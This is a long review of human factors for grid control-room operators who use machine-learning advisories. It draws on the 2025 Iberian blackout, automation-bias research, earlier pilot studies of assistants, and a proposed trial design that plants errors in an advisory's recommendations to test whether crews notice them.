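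In the half hour before the Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025, power and voltage began to swing. The French and Spanish operators responded under a protocol they had agreed beforehand. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* reports that they reduced exports from Spain to France, connected more lines in southern Spain and changed how the direct-current link between the countries operated. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) concludes that these measures damped the swings but raised the voltage, though it stayed within the permitted range. High voltage later caused generators to disconnect in a cascade.

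ENTSO-E's analysis concentrates on how generators and equipment controlled voltage, and does not list poor communication among the main causes. The two crews knew about the swings and acted together. The case shows that crews making a joint plan also need to identify its side effects and assign someone to watch them. Here, someone would have checked before each step how much further the voltage could safely rise.

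The upper voltage limit on the 400-kilovolt network also differed, at 435 kilovolts in Spain and 420 in Portugal, so a reading of 428 would have been acceptable in Spain but too high in Portugal. If a shared display had colored readings by each country's rules, it would have shown the same voltage in two colors. A shared display should show the number and both limits.

Even a perfect awareness system would have helped little once the cascade had started. The first major loss of generation came at 12:32:57, and Spain's alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had disconnected by 12:33:21, 24 seconds later, which is too little time for a useful telephone call.

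### Measuring agreement in a joint drill

These inquiries explain where awareness broke down, but they did not compare crews with and without a shared display. Guttromson and colleagues proposed simulator experiments with operators at separate stations, with and without a new way of sharing information, while researchers varied the number of telephone calls, but they reported no results. A utility that wants to know whether a common display is worth buying will probably have to run its own drill.

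Trainers can pause the simulation in both control rooms at the same moment and ask both crews the same questions about shared requirements, such as the lower limit on a joint line or the neighbor's next action. Suppose each of two pairs of crews answers 20 questions:

| | First pair | Second pair |
|---|---|---|
| Both crews right | 13 | 16 |
| Only one crew right | 6 | 0 |
| Both crews wrong in the same way | 1 | 4 |

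Every crew in this invented example gets 16 answers right, or 80%. The second pair agrees on all 20 questions, so it would get a perfect score on a drill that measured only agreement. But talking could reveal six of the first pair's problems and none of the second pair's four. Trainers should therefore report shared errors separately. They should also time how long a fact known in one control room takes to reach the other, and count how often the listener then acts on it. In 2006, the neighboring control room learned RWE's tripping current quickly enough but did not act on it.

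### When two advisories conflict

Machine-learning advisories could give neighboring operators more information to share, but they could also cause disagreements, for example by using different inputs. If the Landesbergen–Wehrendorf line carried 1,900 amperes, an advisory that used the 3,000-ampere setting would put it at 63% of the tripping current and might recommend nothing. One that used 2,100 would put it at 90% and might recommend immediate action. The crews could settle this in one call if each advisory displayed the limit it had used. If they saw only the recommendations, they might argue about which tool was better.

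Two recommendations that each make sense alone can also cancel each other out. Suppose two lines join two networks, and each line carries 1,040 megawatts against a limit of 1,000. One organization monitors the first line, and its advisory recommends a switching action that moves 60 megawatts to the second. The other organization monitors the second line, and its advisory recommends moving 60 megawatts back. If both crews comply, each line carries 1,040 again, and both crews see their action fail. The organizations have to reduce the total transfer by at least 80 megawatts, because the lines together carry 2,080 against a combined limit of 2,000. Calculating that reduction requires data from both lines, so an advisory that considers only one cannot recommend it reliably.

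Crews who receive conflicting advice should compare measurements, line status, limits and the age of the data before they compare recommendations. In the meantime, they should use the more cautious limit. They also need a deadline, perhaps five minutes, after which the reliability coordinator decides. Resolving a conflict takes time, but both crews also learn from it that something is wrong, as operators could have from AEP's call in 2003.

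### When both receive the same wrong advice

Agreement between advisories may be more dangerous. Suppose two advisories each miss 50 of every 1,000 dangerous situations. If their errors are independent, both will miss only 2.5 in 1,000, so a second opinion is very valuable. But if 40 of the 50 misses come from an error in a network model that both use, both will miss about 40. The second advisory then catches only about 10 of the 50 situations the first misses, although operators may feel just as reassured by it.

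Using tools from different suppliers would not solve this problem if both tools took the status of lines from the same outage database. Joint studies can also leave all their participants unaware of the same risk. According to Power Peak Digest, the regional coordination centers found no violations in their checks before the Iberian blackout and considered the grid secure.

Shared tools could also make telephone calls a weaker check on errors. Guttromson and colleagues found that operators call their neighbors partly because a person or machine may have made an error. AEP's report in 2003 was useful because AEP's indication did not depend on FirstEnergy's alarm software. If both companies had used the same advisory and it had missed the trip, a call to compare its output would have reinforced the mistake. Operators should ask what the neighbor's instruments show before they ask what its advisory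 recommends.

### What each organization should disclose

No trial has yet established how much neighboring control rooms need to tell each other about their advisories. The past cases suggest these items:

| What to disclose | When | What it would help prevent |
|---|---|---|
| The advisory's supplier, version and sources of data | Before use and after every update | Operators taking agreement between two copies of one tool as confirmation |
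| The limits it uses for shared lines, at both ends | Before use and after every change | Different judgments of the same flow, as in 2006 |
| Planned outages it includes, and any change in their timing | As soon as the plan changes | Advice based on an old schedule |
| Whether the alarms, state estimator and advisory are working | Continuously and automatically | A failure that neighbors don't know about, as in 2003 |
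| Any action the operator has chosen that affects shared lines, with its expected effect and side effects | Before the operator acts | Actions that cancel out or overload the neighbor |

Only the last item requires anything from operators during an emergency, and software could send most of it. An advisory tool already records what it recommended and can record whether the operator accepted it. PNNL found that few tools could share this operational status. To avoid adding an alarm in the neighboring control room for every rejected suggestion, the tool should send the message only when an operator chooses an action that would change the flow on a shared line by more than an agreed amount.

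The receiving control room also needs time to respond. E.ON Netz switched the busbars two minutes after RWE's call. RWE could have learned of the planned switching from an automatic message, but it could have raised a useful objection only if its software had calculated within those two minutes that the current would rise.

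## Predicting how operators will rely on a machine's advice

An operator can follow a machine's recommendation, check it first or carry on without it. Most of the evidence for predicting which they will do comes from other fields and goes back more than 40 years. It describes the likely mistakes well but is much weaker on how often experienced people make them.

### What automation leaves to the operator

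*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a review with no experiment of its own, examines what happens when engineers automate an industrial process and keep a person to watch over it. The ironies are results opposite to what the designers expected. Designers may automate because they think operators are unreliable, but they still leave operators the tasks that nobody has worked out how to automate. These include taking over when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual even though automation has left operators with less practice.

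An operator who takes over also needs to know what has been happening. Bainbridge mentions operators of manually controlled plants who arrived 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for the process. Someone who has only watched an automatic system has not built up that knowledge. If an advisory proposed every generator change during an afternoon of heavy flows, the operator may know at 17:00 that all the lines are within their limits without remembering which changes are keeping them there.

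Bainbridge concluded from early vigilance research that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Requiring operators to keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A box that operators must tick before accepting an ML advisory would probably fail for the same reason.

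The most difficult irony is that a person cannot verify a computer's decision by repeating it. Engineers give the decision to the computer because it can consider more factors than a person, and do so faster, so the person can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. RTCA already puts operators in this position. Advice about one overloaded line is easier to check, as long as the operator can see the loadings.

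Bainbridge was mostly concerned with automation that acts on its own. An operator who gets advice from a machine still gives the orders and does the switching, so those skills should last. Skill at diagnosis is more at risk, because people recall knowledge more easily when they use it often, and someone who follows advice gets no practice at working out the answer.

Advice can also fail to help from the start. Bainbridge cites a study by Ephrath in which a computer aid made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well. In other research, Ephrath and Young found that people did better with manual control when they had only one thing to control, but better with an autopilot in a busy cockpit simulator. Help therefore seems most valuable when people have many other tasks, provided they hand over part of the work.

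### Where attention goes

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the experiments on over-reliance and concluded that attention plays a central part in both complacency and automation bias. Complacency appears when a person has several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. In an ice storm, a ringing telephone and an unfinished switching order become more urgent if the operator neglects them, whereas an advisory that has been right for months will probably be right again. So the operator answers the telephone instead of checking the advisory. If nothing goes wrong, skipping the check will seem even safer the next time.

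On this account, telling operators to be careful will achieve little. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as beginners, and simple practice did not remove it. They also found that training and instructions did not prevent automation bias, which affected teams as well as individuals. A second person at the desk is therefore less of a safeguard than it seems, particularly if both people read the same recommendation.

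Complacency also grows when a tool's reliability stays constant instead of varying, according to the summary of earlier research in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026). *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* describes a computer simulation that reproduces both this effect and the benefit of occasionally returning control to the person. People scrutinize a steady tool less than an erratic one, so a utility should expect operators to monitor its advisory less closely as the tool improves.

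Researchers divide automation bias into errors of omission, where operators miss an event that the machine didn't report, as FirstEnergy's operators did in 2003, and errors of commission, where they follow the machine's wrong advice.

Wickens, Clegg and colleagues compared wrong advice with missing advice in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*. Participants ran a simulated process with an aid that diagnosed faults correctly for several trials. The aid then disappeared for one group and gave a wrong diagnosis to another. Both groups did worse, but wrong advice reduced accuracy much more than missing advice. People who lose the aid at least know they have to diagnose the fault themselves. This supports designing an advisory system to withhold doubtful recommendations, even though operators will complain about the gaps.

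In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) distinguished three reasons why people followed wrong advice in experiments with a simulated control task. Some participants did not look at some of the information they needed to check the aid. Others saw that the information conflicted with the advice but discounted the information. A third group looked at the conflicting information without taking it in.

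If an advisory assumes that a breaker is closed when it is open, an operator could miss the error in three ways. The operator might never open the substation page, might see that the line carries no power but blame the instrument, or might look straight at the zero reading without registering it. A shorter route to the substation page would help only in the first case, and an eye tracker would wrongly suggest that the operator had checked in the other two.

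### Out of the loop

Operators may no longer understand a problem once they stop working on it. Endsley and Kiris tested this in 1995 with a navigation task and an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from specialists. They varied how much control participants kept over the decisions, then made the expert system fail. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure, and how much awareness participants lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept.

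Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause of reduced situation awareness was a shift from active to passive processing. Participants who were given an answer had less reason to think about the situation than those who had to find one. If the same happens in grid control rooms, an advisory that tests the operator's own proposal should preserve more awareness than one that begins with a recommendation. It would also save less time, because the operator still has to come up with a proposal.

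### How much to automate

A 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. The degree rises when software takes over later stages of a task or more of the work within a stage. The researchers used four stages, which fit the control room well. Software that filters alarms helps acquire information. RTCA analyzes information when it calculates that losing line 2 would load line 1 to 134.8%. A tool that recommends more generation at Renton selects an action, and a remedial action scheme that disconnects a generator carries one out.

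For each experiment, the researchers ranked the versions of the automation from least to most, ranked the results according to which differences were statistically significant, and correlated the two. A correlation of 1 means that every step up in automation brought a higher result, and −1 means that every step brought a lower one. These were the averages:

| Result | Average correlation with more automation |
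|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 |
| Workload that participants reported | −0.24 (not statistically significant) |

More automation tended to improve routine work but worsen recovery when the automation failed. The effect was unusually strong in Endsley and Kiris's experiment, where the degree of automation had a correlation of −0.84 with both awareness and performance after the failure. Participants reported no change in workload, so asking them how busy they felt would not have revealed the problem.

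The harm appeared most often when automation moved from analyzing information to selecting an action. This suggests that an advisory that recommends a remedy for an overload is riskier than one that only predicts the overload. But in the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, complacency and automation bias appeared with all three aids tested, although only the most automated one caused trouble when people had to return to manual work. Operators could therefore trust even an alarm summary too much, although it only analyzes information.

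These correlations describe how consistently results moved with automation, so a utility cannot use them to estimate how many seconds an operator would lose. "Broke down" means that the automation stopped and people had to do the task by hand, so the meta-analysis is better evidence about an advisory that goes offline than about one that stays online and gives bad advice.

One of the 18 experiments goes against the general pattern. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), 30 participants performed a control task in which the work was divided between person and computer in different ways. Awareness was higher and workload lower when the computer chose among the options. Performance was worse when the person and the computer drew up the list of options together than when either did it alone. This is a reason to avoid grid advisory screens that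 make operators merge their own ideas with a long list from the tool.

### What a check costs

Whether an operator checks too little depends on how long a check takes and how often it finds an error. Suppose an advisory system gives 20 recommendations a shift, 1% of them are wrong, and each takes two minutes to check. Checking them all takes 40 minutes a shift. About one recommendation every five shifts is wrong, so the operator spends 200 minutes on checks for each error found. If checks catch only 80% of errors, because some errors come from data the check also uses, that rises to 250 minutes.

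The operator's own experience is a poor guide to the error rate. The chance of receiving 100 correct recommendations in a row is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so more than a third of operators who check everything for five shifts will find no errors. After 15 shifts, about 5% will still have found none. Operators who keep finding no errors may reasonably begin to doubt that checking is worthwhile.

Operators can sensibly skip some checks. If 1% of recommendations are wrong and checks catch every error, a two-minute check saves time on average when an undetected error would take up more than 200 minutes of the operator's time. An error would clearly take longer than that if the recommendation could overload the last line between Seattle and Renton, but probably not if it adjusts a voltage already well within its limits. Experimenters who count every skipped check as complacency assume that operators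 should check everything. Operators are complacent only if they check less than the risk justifies, and many real control rooms have never measured that risk.

The argument is weaker if errors cluster. Suppose the tool is wrong 0.5% of the time on ordinary days and 10% of the time in storms, when outages create networks unlike its training data. If one recommendation in 19 comes during a storm, the overall error rate is still 1%. But operators would spend 20 minutes checking for each error they found in a storm, against 400 on an ordinary day, and about half of all errors would occur in storms. Operators should therefore check most during storms, when they have the least time. Competing demands on their attention lead them to check less, so a habit of rarely checking that is efficient on ordinary days can become dangerous in a storm.

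Conklin and colleagues propose a way to manage this conflict for sailors who monitor cyber alerts on a submarine. Their system would estimate workload from the vessel's own data, such as its depth and the number of contacts it is tracking. When workload is high, it would handle low-value items itself and show the sailor only the riskiest. They recognize that this could teach people to approve whatever the system does, so they would keep a record of hidden items and regularly force the sailor to review a sample. They have no data from operators yet, and call their central claim a hypothesis. A grid version could use the alarm rate and the number of lines out of service, but during a storm it would have to trust the machine's advice less as well as reduce the operator's workload.

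### What explanations and confidence scores change

If operators could see when advice was doubtful, they could check less and still catch most errors. According to slides hosted by NASA, showing how automation works can make its failures less harmful without reducing its benefits. The slides include the question of whether this is "a free lunch".

The US Army Research Laboratory tested the idea in two experiments where participants supervised a convoy of three vehicles and rerouted it with help from a software assistant. In the experiment where participants knew little about their surroundings, showing the assistant's reasons improved their decisions and reduced automation bias. Adding more detail reversed both effects. An operator may similarly benefit from one line naming the limit and the contingency behind a recommendation, but lose that benefit if given a page of explanation.

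Written reasoning from a language model needs more caution. Conklin and colleagues cite several studies in which such reasoning often failed to match the computation that produced the answer. A model could recommend the wrong generator and justify it with a fluent paragraph about line loadings, and an operator who found the paragraph convincing would still not have checked the recommendation. Measurements and a separate power-flow result are better evidence for a recommendation because the model did not write them.

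The most relevant recent evidence on expert users comes from computer security, where analysts also face more alerts than they can read. Conklin and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Singh and colleagues followed analysts using language models in a working security center. The analysts used the models to make sense of events and gather context, and seldom to reach final decisions. Singh and colleagues recommend showing evidence instead of recommendations. That fits the boundary in the meta-analysis. However, these analysts could choose when to consult a model, so grid operators may respond differently to advice that appears unasked beside an overloaded line.

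A confidence score directs attention more quickly than an explanation, and Wickens and colleagues conclude that a decision aid should indicate when its confidence is low. How much it helps depends on whether the low scores fall on the wrong advice. In the earlier example, an operator receives 500 recommendations in 25 shifts, and five are wrong. Suppose the tool marks 50 of them as low confidence:

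| | Four of the five errors are among the 50 | One of the five errors is among the 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Time to check the 50 | 100 minutes | 100 minutes |
| Time for each error found | 25 minutes | 100 minutes |
| Errors missed by checking only those 50 | 1 | 4 |

A good score reduces the checking time needed to find an error from 200 minutes to 25. A poor score also saves the operator 900 minutes of checking, but the operator misses four errors. Operators cannot tell from the screen whether a score is good or poor, so the utility has to compare past scores with past errors, separately for storms, before it encourages anyone to rely on the scores.

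### Students, experts and rare failures

The most serious objection to this evidence is that most of it comes from experiments on students. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, note that only four of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis included participants who weren't students. They compare those four with their own experiment, which used licensed nuclear operators on a full simulator. Dashes mark results for which they give no figure.

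| Participants | Performance while automation worked | Performance after it broke down | Situation awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military personnel on a task outside their expertise | −0.82 | – | 0 |
| Active-duty military personnel on a futuristic task | 0 | – | 0 |
| Air traffic controllers | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Airline pilots | 1 | – | – |
| Licensed nuclear operators | 0 | – | 1 |

The first four rows average about 0.05 for routine performance, compared with 0.51 across the meta-analysis. The nuclear operators had better awareness when their procedures were more automated. This effect was large, with the degree of automation accounting for 30% of the variation in awareness that other factors in the analysis did not explain. Jamieson and Skraaning conclude that levels of automation have little proven value for predicting performance in complex work.

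Their criticism should make a utility doubt any promised gain in routine performance. It is much weaker evidence about whether experts recover well from a failure, because the only figure for that comes from the controllers. That figure is zero because the experimenters found no significant difference, which can happen in a small study even when a difference exists. In the experiment behind the fourth row, Sarter and Schroeder found that even pilots performed worse when the automation failed, though they performed better when it worked.

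The nuclear result may not carry over to an ML advisory either. A program that steps through a written procedure does something the crew already knows, in an order they can follow, so it could easily improve awareness if it shows the current step clearly. The crew would recognize less in an advisory that proposes an unfamiliar combination of generator changes.

Expertise should help a grid operator most on familiar problems, where a quick calculation can expose bad advice. In an unusual combination of outages, an expert may depend on the tool almost as much as a beginner does. Conklin and colleagues cite research in which people and machines gained most from working together on complex, uncertain tasks where they made different errors. To get that gain on the grid, operators need a source of information that the tool does not have.

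Automation also fails much more often in laboratory experiments than in real use. The assistant in the Army's convoy experiment gave wrong advice about a third of the time. At an error rate of 1%, a grid operator would see about ten wrong recommendations in 1,000, which would take 50 shifts in the example. Frequent errors keep participants alert, so such experiments probably underestimate how far monitoring declines over a year. Experiments that test the response to a first failure avoid this problem, but their participants build trust over minutes or hours, not months.

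Students have little at stake, which could make them less careful than professionals and push the results the other way. Nobody has measured which influence is larger in a transmission control room. The experiments can therefore help predict the direction of an effect, but a utility would have to measure its own crews to find out how large the effect is.

### What to expect in the control room

| Prediction | Conditions | Evidence from the grid | Evidence from other fields |
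|---|---|---|---|
| Advice relieves overload | Reading and checking it take less time than the operator's own analysis, and managers do not fill the time saved | Dispatchers asked for computed options, which shows demand but not relief | Autopilots helped in busy cockpits; Ephrath's computer aid added work |
| Monitoring decays | The advice has been right for a long time, other tasks compete for attention, and errors are hard to see on other displays | In 2003, operators did not suspect that their alarm software had failed | Experiments found complacency in beginners and experts |
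| Operators recover slowly when the advisory stops | They have mostly been approving actions that the tool selected | No direct evidence | Endsley and Kiris's experiment and the meta-analysis, mostly with students |
| Distrust follows early errors | Operators notice an error before they have seen many successes, and nobody explains it | Operators in western North America set RTCA results aside because they knew of errors in its model | Manzey and colleagues found that failures changed behavior more than successes did |

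The prediction about distrust has the best support from grid evidence, although the interviews behind it dealt more with long-standing faults than early ones. The prediction about monitoring draws on a single grid incident and a much larger body of experiments outside the grid. The prediction about slow recovery relies entirely on evidence from outside the grid, and the doubts about student participants apply most strongly to it.

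One crew can show both over-reliance and disuse, partly because its members have different early experiences with the same tool. If each operator receives 20 recommendations a shift and 1% are wrong, each has about an 18% chance of receiving at least one wrong recommendation on the first shift. Among 20 operators, about four would receive wrong advice on their first shift, while about seven would receive none in their first five shifts. If failures affect trust more than successes do, the four may come to distrust the tool, while the seven may stop checking its advice.

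Experience may not correct either group. Operators who do not check the tool's advice find few of its errors, and those who ignore the tool see few of its successes, so each group's level of trust seems justified. The experiments on alerting tools suggest that false alarms would add to the distrust.

The same person can also switch between relying on a machine and overriding it. Bainbridge quotes Sinaiko's observation that people let a computer do most of the work when loads were light but overrode it much more often when loads were heavy. That seems to conflict with the finding that complacency grows under load. Conklin and colleagues expect overload to make people either abandon the display or approve whatever it shows.

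Whether a busy grid operator ignores a tool's advice or accepts it may depend on how familiar the problem is. An operator who recognizes the problem can act from experience faster than they can read the advice, and will probably ignore it. An operator facing an unfamiliar combination of outages has no quick answer and little time to work one out, and will probably accept the tool's recommendation. This is an inference from how experienced operators make decisions, and no experiment with grid operators has tested it. If it is right, operators will follow advice mainly on problems where they cannot easily check it.

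An average acceptance rate would hide this pattern. If half of the recommendations during a storm concern familiar problems and half unfamiliar ones, the crew could accept 50% of the advice without checking any of it, and a manager reading the log might mistake that for careful judgment.

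## Testing an AI assistant with operators before it is used

To find out whether operators check a tool's advice before accepting it, a utility has to put its own operators in a simulator with the tool and make some of the advice wrong. It can't tell this from a log of accepted advice. Much of the published work on AI assistants for the grid demonstrates software instead. These demonstrations can show that a program finds a good switching action in seconds, but they don't test whether an operator in a storm will understand the advice, believe it or notice that it is wrong.

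### One participant at PNNL

PNNL's pilot, described in *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, tested a recommender with a person. The tool, ACAT, works out a series of steps to clear a violation found by contingency analysis. A neural network checks whether the steps would cause new violations, and the tool then displays the steps as text on a large monitor. ACAT was at level 3 on a nine-level scale of technical readiness, and its developers had trained it on a single power network with a fixed layout.

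The only participant was a domain expert who had not used the test network before. Over three part-days, this person worked through seven scenarios, both with ACAT and with only the operating procedures, and never repeated a scenario on the same day. The completion times below appear to be in seconds.

| Scenario | Difficulty | Without ACAT | Repeat without ACAT | With ACAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
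| High voltage, northern region | Easy | 591 | 194 | 0 (solved from memory) |
| High voltage, western region | Easy | 462 | 190 | 103 |
| Line overloads | Easy | 417 | – | 630 |
| Overload after losing a transformer | Medium | 468 | 150 | 918 |
| Risk of voltage collapse after losing a line | Medium | 605 | – | 721 |
| Voltage collapse after losing a transformer | Medium | 289 | – | 148 |
| Possible blackout, with contingency analysis not solving | Hard | 560 | – | 746 |

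The participant took 17% longer on average with ACAT, excluding the scenario solved from memory. The difference was not statistically significant, and practice had a much larger effect. In the three scenarios that the participant repeated without the tool, the second attempt took 59 to 68% less time. The participant used ACAT on the first attempt in at least four scenarios, which would make the tool look slow even if it did not slow the participant down.

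The participant cleared every violation in most attempts, with or without ACAT. In four of the seven scenarios, the solutions with ACAT involved more switching or larger changes in generation. On a five-point scale, average trust in ACAT was between 1.7 and 2.3 in five scenarios, compared with 3.0 to 3.3 for the procedures. Workload questionnaire scores differed little, but heart-rate variability suggested a higher workload with ACAT in four of the six scenarios that the researchers could analyze.

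The interviews were more useful than these numbers. ACAT identified equipment by bus number (a bus is a connection point in the network model), but operators know substations by name. It often recommended disconnecting customers, which the participant never needed to do, and it never suggested switching a line or starting an idle power plant. The participant said that interpreting the advice took longer than solving the problem without it. In several scenarios the participant ignored the tool, so some of the trials "with ACAT" were done with the tool displayed on the wall but not used.

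A utility should first run a pilot with one person to find and fix obvious faults, such as wrong names on a screen, so that a larger trial does not waste operators' time. A pilot this small cannot show how much time the tool saves or how often operators miss its errors.

### Assistants demonstrated as software

In *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (2020), Marot, Rozier and colleagues propose an assistant that would replace dozens of separate screens with a single interface organized around tasks. Operators could question it as well as receive its advice. The concept comes from RTE, the company that runs France's transmission grid, where operators mostly search for solutions by hand and test them in a simulator. Marot and colleagues warn that persuasive recommendations could gradually erode operators' knowledge of their own grid, and they define an assistant as something that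 makes work more efficient while still developing operators' skills. By that definition, a trial needs to measure the effect on operators' skills as well as on their speed.

*Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (Fuxjäger, Kozak and colleagues, 2023) describes a prototype that searches for remedies when it predicts an overload and shows the operator a ranked list in under three seconds. The operator can simulate each option before confirming one. Its software learned by trial and error on a simulated network of 118 substations.

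In tests on about 245 simulated days with congestion, one version that combined switching with changes in generation left 0.39% of the congestion that would have occurred without action. Changing generation alone left 0.68% and required about five times as much change in generation. These results are good, but the software chose the actions itself, so they don't measure how well operators would do with its advice. The three seconds also cover only computing time, not the time needed to interpret the advice, which is what slowed PNNL's participant.

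Fuxjäger and colleagues also tested what happens when the forecast is wrong. They planned switching actions for one wind forecast, then changed the wind output by 10% everywhere, or by 25% in opposite directions in the east and west. More than three-quarters of the actions still reduced congestion compared with doing nothing, but a few made the overloads much worse. An operator would find such an action hard to reject, because it looks right in any simulation that uses the same forecast.

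Other tools are at a similar stage. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes GridOptions, which offers operators several plans for preventing congestion over the next 24 hours. It has a simple interface and works separately from other control-room software. The paper leaves open how far such support improves operators' decisions, learning and trust, and calls for measures of the tool's uncertainty and robustness.

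*Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (Picault and Goubet, 2026) describes a system, built at RTE, that connects language models to the simulation software engineers use for grid studies. In preliminary tests, the system completed a multi-step contingency analysis on standard test networks and on networks of realistic size. Picault and Goubet plan to check the individual software functions first, then whole studies run by the model, and finally how early adopters at RTE use the system. That order makes sense because operators' opinions of the tool would soon be out of date if they were collected before its calculation errors were fixed. The software also filters long results before passing them to the model, so the user studies should include a case where the filter removes something important.

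The National Renewable Energy Laboratory's eGridGPT also belongs in this group. Choi and colleagues describe how its language model could write a program to run a stability study and, if the study predicted cascading outages, write another to test changes in generation or switching. Someone planning a trial may find its simulator more useful. The simulator models 8,387 substations in western North America and can replay years of recorded data, so operators could work through a real day from the past.

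### A controlled comparison in a chemical plant

The nearest controlled experiment comes from chemical engineering. In *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) had 47 students run a simulated formaldehyde plant. (The reported group sizes, 23 without AI and 25 with it, add up to 48.) Both groups had an alarm list and written procedures on screen. The AI group also had a panel that showed the likely cause of a problem, sometimes before any alarm, and a shortened procedure. The panel often gave an exact setting for a valve or pump.

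Each participant worked through three scenarios of 15 to 18 minutes. In the first, automatic pressure control failed in a methanol tank. In the second, the tank lost its main nitrogen supply. The third began with a temperature-control failure and developed into a flood of alarms. The researchers recorded eye movements, pulse, skin conductance and every action, and gave participants questionnaires on workload and awareness.

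The AI group reacted sooner, recovered faster and followed the prescribed actions more accurately. They also had fewer alarms and opened fewer process diagrams. But about the same share of each group returned the plant to a safe state. During the alarm flood, participants with the panel found it difficult to recover the plant and precisely follow the recommended values, which changed with the state of the plant. Abbas and colleagues conclude that the software should allow for human delay. Advice to grid operators would need the same allowance, because the flow on a line may change before an operator has read the advice, telephoned a power station and waited for it to respond.

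The paper contradicts itself about situation awareness. Its results and discussion say awareness was lower in the AI group, while its abstract and conclusion say the panel increased it. *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024), a companion paper, supports the first version. It reports better performance and lower workload, but warns that awareness may fall as operators become too dependent on the guidance. Both papers come from the same research program, so the companion paper is not independent confirmation. The awareness scores also came from questionnaires, which are a poor way to detect what people have missed.

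The results for overall performance also conflict. Abbas and colleagues rate the group without AI higher in one passage and the AI group higher in another. They say they graded overall performance by recovery time, on which the AI group did better, so they may have read the scale backwards in the first passage. They compare group averages without reporting significance tests, so small differences may be due to chance.

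For a utility, the most important limitation is that the researchers treated the recommended settings as the best possible ones. Participants who followed them closely tended to recover faster, as expected with correct advice. The experiment therefore provides substantial evidence about how correct advice benefits beginners, but it does not show whether they would have noticed wrong advice.

Participants also used the panel in different ways, which averages hide. Eye tracking showed that some looked only at the AI panel, some looked only at the ordinary procedures, and some compared the two. One student who compared them took longer to recover and had more alarms than one who followed the panel's exact settings. This compares only two students, but it shows how an experiment without seeded errors can make checking the AI's advice look like poor performance.

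### Choosing the crews and the comparisons

A sound trial needs working operators with current certification, because students and engineers lack the experience that makes some errors easy to spot. The operators should work in their usual crews and at their usual desks. Choi and colleagues report that operators have about eight monitors each, so a trial that shows the assistant's advice alone on one screen would exaggerate how much attention it would get in the control room.

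The scenarios should include at least one alarm flood replayed from the utility's own records, at its original speed and with the telephone calls. If engineers have rationalized the alarms since that flood, they should apply the new settings before the replay. Otherwise evaluators will credit the assistant with an improvement that better alarm settings could provide alone. The trial should also include quiet periods, when operators have time to check the assistant's advice but little reason to expect trouble.

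PNNL's participant did not feel able to trust ACAT without knowing how reliable it was. Operators should therefore practice with the advisory until their use of it settles, and see its record of right and wrong advice on past events. The trial can then compare these conditions:

| Condition | What the utility learns from it |
|---|---|
| Crew without the advisory | Whether the advisory improves on present practice |
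| Advisory without a crew | Whether the crew improves on the advice |
| Crew with the advisory working normally | How much time and effort it saves or costs |
| Crew with a seeded error | Whether the crew notices bad advice |
| Crew with an advisory that stops partway | Whether the crew can take over |

Trials often don't test the advisory alone, although this test needs no operators and can use thousands of saved cases. Suppose that in 100 simulated problems, crews alone find an acceptable solution to 80, the advisory alone to 88, and crews with the advisory to 84. A manager who saw only the two crew results would conclude that the tool had helped, but wouldn't know that it did better alone. The crews might have corrected 4 of the advisory's 12 failures and replaced 8 of its 88 good solutions with unacceptable ones (88 + 4 − 8 = 84).

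That result would call for a clearer display or more training. It would not justify letting the software act alone, because the 100 problems include only situations that the designers thought of. If crews corrected 6 of the software's failures and spoiled 4 of its successes, they would solve 90 of the 100 problems with it, more than either would alone.

Crews should not face the same simulated storm both with and without the tool, because practice could easily hide the tool's effect, as it did at PNNL. The trainers can prepare two storms of similar difficulty. Half of the crews use the tool in the first storm and the other half in the second, so neither practice nor an easier storm favors one condition.

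### Planting errors that operators could find

A seeded error should resemble one the tool could make, and something on the operator's other displays should reveal it. If nothing does, a miss shows that the control room lacks information, not that the operator failed to check.

| Seeded error | Evidence available to the operator |
|---|---|
| The advice assumes that an open breaker is closed | The line carries no power |
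| A summary omits an overheating transformer | The alarm is on the separate high-priority display |
| A switching action relies on an outdated wind forecast | Measured wind output differs from the forecast |
| The advisory picks the right generator but changes its output too little | The loadings on two parallel lines still add up to well over 100% |
| The advice disconnects customers unnecessarily | The generation display shows a plant ready to start |

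Before the trial, two experienced operators who will not take part should have plenty of time to look for each error. If they cannot find an error, the trainers should replace it or record it as undetectable.

Trainers also have to count how often operators reject good advice, because an operator who rejected everything would catch every seeded error. Suppose one operator rejects all 10 wrong recommendations and 60 of 100 right ones, while another rejects 8 of the wrong ones and 5 of the right ones. The first catches every error but loses most of the tool's benefit. Whether the second is safe enough depends on what the two missed errors would have done to the network.

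The timing of seeded errors matters because the first error changes how people treat everything that follows. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026), an experiment on advising students about courses, avoided this problem by assigning each participant to only one condition. Few utilities have enough operators for that, but they can compare normal advice with no advice first and leave the seeded errors for the last sessions. The main seeded error for each operator should come late in a long run of correct advice, when complacency is most likely.

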